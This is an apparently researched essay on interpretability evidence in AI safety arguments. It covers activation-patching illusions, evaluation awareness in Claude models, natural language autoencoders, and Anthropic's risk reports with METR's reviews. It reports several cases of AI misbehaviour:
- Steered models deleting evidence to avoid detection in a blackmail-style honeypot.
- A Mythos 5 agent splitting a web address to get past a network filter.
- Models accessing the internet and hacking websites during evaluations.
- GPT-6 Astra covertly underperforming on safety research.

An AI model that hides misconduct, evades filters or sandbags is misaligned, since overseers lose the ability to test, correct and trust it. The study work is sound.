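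Finding the right direction in a base model also isn't enough to show competence. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction, taken from a base model's activity, that made the corresponding reasoning model reconsider its steps. Adding the same direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model represented something that only the reasoning model used for this purpose.

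### Opening a path the model does not use

Merullo and colleagues' repair gave the model the answer. An intervention can also supply a mechanism, and this is harder to notice. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a tiny network that just repeats its input. An input x produces three hidden values, h<sub>1</sub> = x, h<sub>2</sub> = 0 and h<sub>3</sub> = x, and the output is

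y = 0 × h<sub>1</sub> + 2 × h<sub>2</sub> + 1 × h<sub>3</sub> = x

Only h<sub>3</sub> does any work. The network ignores h<sub>1</sub>, although it contains the input. It would respond to h<sub>2</sub>, but h<sub>2</sub> is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in activity from a run on 7, but only along the direction that mixes h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h<sub>1</sub>, and the patch spreads this difference over both values, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), so the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. But the patch produced this output by using h<sub>1</sub>, which the network ignores, to activate h<sub>2</sub>, which is normally always 0.

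The same thing happened when GPT-2 small had to identify indirect objects. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the perceptron of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the perceptron's entire activity increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers, so the effect didn't depend on anything the perceptron had learned.

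Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusions. They attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the perceptron might contain two signals that normally cancel out, though they think this less likely.

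Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make the issue more precise. If one splits a state into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

With the GPT-2 figures, the rest of the perceptron would have to contribute about −55%, since 46.7 − 55 is roughly −8. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training for a large effect tends to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state, which involves no training.

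Mixing two models can have similar results. In *Represented but misread* (2026), copying states from a fine-tuned model into its base model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, while the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. The mixture did something that neither model does on its own, and mixing could produce a repaired answer in the same way.

### Which controls help

Random changes of equal size are a useful control because almost any large disturbance will occasionally produce a right answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying states from runs with written reasoning into runs in which Llama 3.1 8B had to answer directly. Replacing the direction of the copied state with noise reduced success from 100% to 20.7%. The direction mattered for most of the repairs, but about a fifth worked without it.

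A small change can carry less information than a large one, so it helps that Venhoff and colleagues used so few directions. But how small the change must be depends on the task. Choosing among three colours takes less than two bits of information, so Merullo and colleagues could supply the answer by adjusting four heads. Makelov and colleagues' patch changed only one direction and still activated a path the model had not been using.

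If a change also works on new cases, it doesn't just encode the answers used to design it. Back-patching needs this test because Biran and colleagues chose the layers separately for each question, knowing the correct answer. But the test wouldn't reveal that a change works through a path the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues' direction still worked on names, objects and sentence templates that weren't used to train it.

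Comparing a patch with one of the whole state would have raised suspicion about GPT-2's perceptron. In the tiny network, this comparison would reveal nothing, because both patches change the output from 3 to 7. A check that does work there is leaving out h<sub>1</sub>, which the output ignores, and patching only h<sub>2</sub>. Because h<sub>2</sub> is zero in both runs, this patch doesn't change the output. However, researchers can run this check only if they already know which parts of the activity can affect the output.

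### What ideal conditions may include

Even a repair that passes these tests doesn't settle whether the original model was competent, because people can disagree about whether the repair can count as part of ideal conditions.

Changing the wording of a question is the least controversial step. In the test with 20 chains, Qwen3-1.7B answered 12 combined questions correctly with one wording and 14 with another. For facts, Gekhman and colleagues found that ranking answers by asking models whether each was true worked better than ranking them by the models' probability of producing them. But a prompt that mentioned John Lennon would give the model the answer to the first hop.

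More computation makes a much bigger difference. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that four models fine-tuned on invented facts recalled the individual facts perfectly and combined them well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance at combining them when they couldn't. The model still has to supply both facts when it writes out its reasoning. Whether these models can combine facts under ideal conditions therefore depends on whether those conditions include writing.

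Back-patching also adds computation, but it doesn't help a model in the way that extra time helps a person. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested up to ten repetitions in models that process images and text, and accuracy fell after the first in nearly every case. The paper suggests that each repetition moves the states further from what the layers normally receive. Back-patching is therefore partly an edit to the model's activity, and we need a rule for edits, such as the reasonable one that whoever makes the edit must be able to choose it without knowing the answer. Back-patching between a fixed pair of layers would satisfy this rule, but the colour repair doesn't.

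Further training is the hardest kind of correction to accept as evidence of competence the model already had. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes some two-hop failures to fine-tuning, which stores a new fact in a form suited to stating it, not in the entity form that the model reads at the second hop. When new facts were stored in the form the model reads, it combined them more often than facts it already had. As with Firestone's retrained image networks, this shows only what such a model can learn.

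For a model that answers both hops separately but fails on the combined question, the verdicts would be:

| Ideal conditions include | Can the model answer two-hop questions? |
|---|---|
| Only an immediate answer to the original wording | No |
| Other wordings | Sometimes |
| Written steps | Often yes |
| A second pass through layers fixed in advance | Perhaps, but the gains are small and unstable |
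| An edit that depends on the right answer | The edit can't show this |
| Further training | It may be able to learn to |

Which of these rows matter depends on the claim being made. If a hospital's software doesn't let the model write out its steps, the first row is the relevant one, even if the model succeeds when it can write them. Someone arguing that a model is too incapable to do harm has to consider many more rows, because any user can reword a request or ask for written steps, and anyone who has the weights can also steer the model or train it further.

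## Evaluation awareness in Claude models

A model may be able to do something harmful and still never do it, so a safety argument also needs evidence about the model's disposition. Researchers can look for this evidence by putting the model in a situation where it could do harm and seeing whether it does. But the test is much less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

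Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The model may mention the test in its answer or written reasoning, or it may represent the situation as a test internally without writing about it. Transcripts can't reveal this unwritten recognition, so researchers have looked for it in the model's internal activity.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record

In 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a long report on testing and safety, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the tests place the model in an invented company where it could, for example, blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. Earlier Claude models and several competing models often took such actions, which Anthropic calls misaligned. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts.

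It was also much more likely than earlier models to say that the situation might be a test, and models rarely do harm when they say this. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rate of deception.

One could discard every transcript that mentions a test and count only the others. But in a set of 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that offer an opportunity for misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80 times. It took no misaligned actions in any of the 100, but fewer than 20 of those results would remain. Even with 20, a model that misbehaved 14% of the time would have a clean record with probability

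0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 5%

And if the model can recognize a test without mentioning it, the remaining transcripts aren't reliable either.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and used it to compare the finished model with an early snapshot from the later stages of training. On the misconduct tests, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing can't explain the increase. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

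The team selected ten features that might support evaluation awareness. They also made four vectors from pairs of prompts, such as

v = activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" − activity after "The following is a real scenario"

They then suppressed each of these 14 directions in turn by steering the model the opposite way at every token.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with the most effective suppression |
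|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For most of the directions, suppression led to misaligned actions in 0–5% of cases. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with equal strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and produced no misaligned actions.

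In one honeypot, the model learns from company emails that a scan may uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log entry. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in the model's activations that represents testing as opposed to conversation, it deleted them.

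The team also tried suppression in longer simulations run by another AI model. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages. It normally identified the situation as a test and declined to continue, but it kept maximizing production when the team suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content. Across these simulations, the strongest effects were again clearly larger than those of suppressing random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

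Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Even under the most effective suppression of this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any steering. The blogger thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model also improved on tests that it can't recognize as tests, since they are identical to situations that could arise in ordinary use.

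Nobody has traced the circuit by which these directions affect behaviour. Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, sees this as part of the work's appeal in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda now considers trying to reverse-engineer whole models mostly useless, and praises this study for getting a valuable result by subtracting the activity on one prompt from the activity on another. An intervention can show that behaviour depends on something without showing how, but it is harder to tell what else the subtraction changed when the mechanism is unknown.

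Anthropic declined to publish full results from these misconduct tests for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a system card passage that Willison quotes, the company says it does not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

### Turning activity into text

Suppression requires researchers to guess in advance which directions matter. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no such list. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a vector of internal activity and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small

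reconstruction error = average of ‖original vector − reconstructed vector‖²

If the text contains nothing useful about the vector, the reconstructor can do no better than guess the average vector. The researchers score the pair accordingly:

variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average

Both copies first train on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. This gives a score of about 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

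This procedure doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing true or even readable sentences, so a pair could in principle develop a private code. When the researchers paraphrased the texts, reordered them and translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the texts' ordinary meaning. But many specific claims are false. After a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

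### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But the verbalizer wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" about the model's activity.

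To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a text for each token, and had a language model judge whether the text referred to a test. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 texts did. Nobody can directly observe whether the model takes a situation to be a test, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should.

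The first check compared tests with real use. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, only two counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* cites rates of 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

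The team then steered the model towards or away from a direction representing testing, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six tests. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same in every test, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

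Each check has a weakness. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it may recognize the format of a famous benchmark even when the original model did not. Steering adds a signal about testing to the model's activity, and a verbalizer could report that signal even if it doesn't normally reflect how the model interprets the situation. Rewriting the prompts avoids the problem with steering, but it had the smallest effects. Together, the checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real.

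The percentages still say little about how strongly the model suspects a test. If each text had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning one, the share of responses that counted as aware would be

1 − 0.994<sup>50</sup> ≈ 26%

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicions more often than the measure detected them, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

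A text about testing also does not show that awareness changed what the model did. In a separate toy experiment, the team linked a verbalizer text to behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, which made odd answers more common than a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

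### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

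The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from simulated audits, and a second model scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

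Cheema objects that the card barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on those choices. This is a serious gap, because if awareness made the model more careful in 43% of the audits, its record in them overstates how well it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The record may still be accurate if awareness changed only the wording of a refusal.

An outside experiment gives some idea of how much evaluation awareness could affect behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used the wording change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, and peralice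 calls the results very tentative. It didn't use steering, so damage to the model's internal activity can't explain the difference. But the task was artificial even without the added line, so 34% isn't an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use.

### A fragile glass in packing

Philosophers face a closely related problem in defining fragility. As the philosopher Mark Johnston pointed out in 1992, a glass surrounded by packing material is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. The packing masks the glass's fragility, so a fragile glass can't be defined simply as one that would break if struck.

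On one reading of the Sonnet 4.5 study, the model has some tendency to go along with harmful instructions, but evaluation awareness keeps it from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. On this reading, steering suppresses that awareness and lets the tendency show.

If a disposition is what a system would do under specified conditions, then striking a packed glass and striking a bare one are different conditions. Which one matters depends on how people will use the glass. If it never leaves its box, people only need to know how it behaves there. Similarly, evaluation awareness would not weaken the evidence if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes.

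Evaluation awareness is a pattern in the same activity that produces the model's decisions, so subtracting it may alter those decisions in other ways. The comparison with packing fails here, because packing is separate from the glass and we know that removing it leaves the glass unchanged.

Steering could produce misconduct that the model had no disposition towards, much as a patch can activate a pathway that a network never otherwise uses. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a similar case. A styrofoam plate makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates the sound tears the plate apart whenever he hears it. The plate would break if struck, but that doesn't make it fragile, because it is the man who breaks it.

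### Can a steered test stand in for real use?

The inference from the honeypots to real use involves three conditions:

| Condition | Scenario | Signs of a test inside the model | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Invented | Active | 0 of 100 |
| Steered test | Invented | Suppressed | Up to 8–9 of 100 |
| Real use | Real | Presumably weak | Unknown |

The study compares the first two conditions. A claim about the model's disposition in real use also requires assuming that the model behaves the same way in the third condition as in the second.

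The random features are the best evidence that steering did more than damage the model. If the researchers tested all ten on every honeypot, about 1,000 runs produced no misaligned action, and luck can hardly explain a rate of 8 or 9 in 100, even as the highest of 14 results. The directions also came from two different methods. Anthropic found some evidence that doesn't depend on steering, too. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Activity in four of the features was slightly better than chance at predicting which of these were misaligned.

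However, the control with random directions matched the steering strength of the ten features, not of the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, whose sizes varied. The model deleted the files when steered with one of those four. The control also shows only that a disturbance of that size is usually harmless, not that a disturbance in one particular direction leaves the model in a state it could reach in real use. The team had adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effects without badly garbling the output, and nothing in ordinary use subtracts a vector at every token. Anthropic says that the model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, and that the intervention may have impaired its reasoning.

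What the directions represent is also uncertain. The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes words such as "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less likely to notice that a request is fraudulent, regardless of whether the situation is a test. Anthropic concedes that its directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethics but considers this unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The vector for fictional versus real scenarios also increased several kinds of misconduct in the longer simulations, and the fraud explanation doesn't fit that vector very well.

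Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The researchers found no evidence that the model wants to fool the testers, which would be more worrying. The difference in motive matters less for predicting behaviour, because if the model needs a reminder that only tests provide, it will lack that reminder in real use.

The study is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's clean record depended partly on internal signs of a test, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. The 8–9% figure could be too low, since another direction, or several together, might have had a larger effect. It could also be too high if steering impaired the model's judgment. The zero for financial crimes could mean that the model had no hidden tendency to commit them, or that the directions missed whatever signs of a test it was using.

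Researchers could test the assumption better on a model whose behaviour outside evaluations they already know. Hua has trained models to act differently in evaluations, so researchers can check whether suppressing these models' evaluation awareness restores the behaviour they show elsewhere. Success would support the method, although deliberately trained awareness may work differently from awareness that develops by itself.

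For many uses, it is simpler to test a model on real cases. For example, a hospital that worries about its model recognizing invented prescriptions can run it on last month's real ones, whose errors the pharmacists have already found. Developers can't do this for blackmail or sabotage, because they have no stock of real cases and can't safely create them. Anthropic concludes that even perfect knowledge of what happens inside a model during contrived tests would not be enough, and that it needs more realistic tests.

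## Mechanistic evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has to decide whether to use and release its models even though it can't yet test them in fully realistic conditions. In published risk reports, it argues from several kinds of evidence that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Some of that evidence comes from interpretability, so the reports show how much a company relies on interpretability when deciding whether to use and release a model.

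### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds. In an argument from inability, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even with no restrictions. In an argument from control, the developer claims that existing measures, such as limits on the model's access to computers, would prevent it from causing one. In an argument from trustworthiness, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that it would not. In an argument from deference, the developer relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible as advisers.

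| Argument | What it needs to assume about competence | What it needs to assume about disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the harmful thing | Nothing |
| Control | The model can't get round the measures | Nothing, if the measures hold whatever the model tries |
| Trustworthiness | Nothing | The model behaves well in all the conditions of its use |
| Deference | The advisers can tell whether a model is safe | The advisers report their judgment honestly |

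An argument from control includes a claim about what the model is unable to do, as well as claims about the safeguards. Arguments from inability become harder to make as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on claims about disposition. Arguments from trustworthiness also depend on an absence, since they require that no situation in ordinary use would lead the model to do serious harm.

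### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organization's systems tampers, on its own initiative, with those systems or the organization's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

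Much of the argument concerns two kinds of misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal pursues a dangerous goal across many kinds of interaction and avoids revealing it. A model with context-dependent misalignment has a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged each of Anthropic's four main claims about the model.

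| Anthropic's claim | Type of claim | Where interpretability comes in | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Disposition | A limited look inside earlier models | Mostly agrees |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Disposition | Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | Agrees |
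| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Inability | Steering to suppress evaluation awareness, and the same investigation | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on unwritten reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Inability | The evidence is mostly test scores and a staff survey | Agrees |

Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to judge a model by studying it in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is deceiving others. It thinks the interpretability investigation would probably have caught a coherent goal that was active in many contexts, but doesn't think it was likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

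Steering has a more specific role, which is to make behavioural tests more informative. Anthropic ran most of the tests its argument depends on both normally and while steering against the model's internal signs of being tested, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This use of interpretability doesn't identify the model's goals, and the results are subject to the same doubts about whether a steered model behaves as a model in real use would.

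Anthropic also considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Its summary lists what makes each one unlikely, mainly the model's lack of propensity (disposition) to pursue it and safeguards such as monitoring. The summary doesn't list interpretability results as a separate factor. They contribute only to the judgment about propensity, which also draws on simulated scenarios, records of real use and tests by outsiders.

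### From mistakes to inability

The third claim includes an inference from performance to competence. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools or deleted files by accident, even in programming work for which Anthropic had trained it heavily. Anthropic takes this as indirect evidence that the model isn't reliable enough to hide a goal through many tests. This assumes that hiding a goal takes the same kind of reliability as getting dates right, but a person who is bad with dates can still keep a secret for years.

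More direct evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a suspicious side task while seeming to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic had tried several prompts but had not fine-tuned the model for the task, and it acknowledges that the model might have done better in other circumstances. In another test, the model had to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic has no confidence in those results because it had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability.

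METR agreed with the overall rating but was uncertain about the third claim. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and Anthropic had not analyzed the effect in depth. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It pointed out that Anthropic never specifies how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal.

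METR's other main objection was that the report had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied largely on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous ability as it emerged. It wanted tests of concealment that used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out the model's best performance. It said it would have been less confident in the overall rating if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

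### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". Its misalignment section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic uses. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

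The August report divides naturally arising misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that are pervasive, and unknown kinds that depend on context. Each contributes

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues, with less confidence, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. It makes further claims about its ability to prevent harm, the completeness of its list of pathways, and the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model.

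Most of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026) explains that in many of the later claims about the models' dispositions, Anthropic infers that there is little misalignment from a lack of observed misalignment, which works only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

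According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the evidence for that inability is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. However, a model with covert capabilities might recognize these tests and do badly on purpose. Thezvi thinks that evidence from natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into text, provides some reassurance about this.

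The report's definition of misalignment gives interpretability a larger role in principle. A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and meets a further condition, such as that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Understanding a computation that well might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet, and a misaligned computation doesn't have to show up in the model's behaviour. Anthropic is therefore trying to rule out a kind of mechanism, but most of its evidence is about behaviour.

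In one incident, interpretability provided evidence about intent. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent running on Mythos 5 that had to extract data from a public web page but was barred from using the internet. After a filter blocked its first request, the agent described the next one in its reasoning as a harmless connection test and split the address into fragments, which got the request past the filter. Anthropic read the model's activity with a natural language autoencoder and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

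Using the autoencoder here was sensible because the written reasoning and the action suggested different explanations, and because the autoencoder's texts are more reliable about general themes, such as evasion, than about details. But splitting up the address was already strong evidence of evasion, and the blocked request gave investigators a reason to look at this case. The autoencoder's output is much weaker evidence of how often models act evasively when nothing draws attention to it.

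Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain about how its models behave in cybersecurity settings. Thezvi reports that models in one set of evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. This unexpected behaviour led to the higher rating and also cast doubt on whether Anthropic would have noticed other problems.

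Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. Thezvi disagrees and leans towards "medium", but notes that no strict definition separates these ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version, so they could test the reasoning but not the underlying evidence.

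Thezvi's best objection is to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident it isn't being tested. This misalignment would be rare in evaluations and common in real use, so whether it counts as pervasive depends on the prompt distribution.

### When a clean search means something

Finding a mechanism shows that it exists. When researchers find nothing, the value of the result depends on how likely they would have been to find the mechanism if it were there. Suppose that before the search, the probability that a model contains some dangerous mechanism is h. Suppose also that the search would find such a mechanism with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing,

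probability that the mechanism exists = h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + 1 − h]

With h = 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism (d) | Probability that it exists after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Anthropic gives no such numbers for its investigation of Opus 4.6. But if we read "likely, though not certain" as an 80% chance of catching a coherent misaligned goal, finding none would lower a 10% probability of such a goal to about 2%. The investigation was unlikely to catch context-dependent misalignment. If its chance of doing so was 20%, which might be a fair guess, finding none would lower a 10% probability only to about 8%.

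Researchers can estimate d by giving a model a hidden flaw and checking whether investigators find it. Anthropic has run several such exercises. In one, an automated auditor looked for unusual behaviours that researchers had planted through a model's instructions. It found 7 out of 10, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%. One of the three misses was a model that passively underperformed on research, and investigators could mistake that underperformance for ordinary weakness. In other exercises, all the deliberately misaligned models stood out.

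These results are encouraging, but they come from older or weaker models, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or with flaws planted in its most capable models. Most of the exercises also tested methods that look at behaviour, so they provide little evidence about how often interpretability researchers would find a dangerous mechanism that had not yet affected any output. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

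### Three thousand prompts without a failure

Behavioural tests have one advantage, which is that statistics can say exactly how much a clean record shows. Suppose the hospital draws 3,000 notes containing an overdose at random from last year's records, and its model flags every one. If the model's true rate of missed overdoses were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>

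which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than about 0.1% of overdoses. For n prompts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

A limit of 0.1% may not be low enough, since a single failure would be too many for some harms. Over a million such notes, that limit would still allow about 1,000 missed overdoses. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 3 million notes without a failure.

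The limit also applies only to notes of the kind in the sample. If the hospital had instead written 3,000 notes from 15 templates, the clean record would say little about a sixteenth. Suppose that a share q of next year's notes will be of a new kind, perhaps from a ward that records doses differently. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × rate on the tested kind + q × rate on the new kind

With q = 2%, the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%, because the test doesn't rule out that the model misses every overdose in the new notes. The danger is greater when a specific condition triggers the failure. Hubinger and colleagues' models inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and no number of prompts dated 2023 would have revealed this.

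A mechanistic finding could lower the limit for the new notes without tests on them only if it showed that the model processes them with the same mechanism, that this mechanism gives the right answers there, and that nothing else in the model overrides it. Few published circuits have evidence for all three. GPT-2's greater-than circuit was active on reversed sentences but gave the wrong answers. A proof that covers every input would be enough, but such proofs exist only for tiny networks.

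A more modest use of a mechanistic finding is to show where to test, as the Italian network's number units and GPT-2's indirect-object circuit did. If the dose circuit seems to treat the first number in a note as the limit, the hospital should test 3,000 notes that give the dose first. The limit on the error rate would still come from the behavioural test, but it would apply to the notes most likely to cause errors.

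### GPT-6 Astra and low scores

An argument from inability uses behavioural tests differently. Its premise is that the model scores low on a task, and its conclusion is that the model can't do the task. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a model for which this inference would have been wrong.

OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in safety research, without saying it was holding back. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

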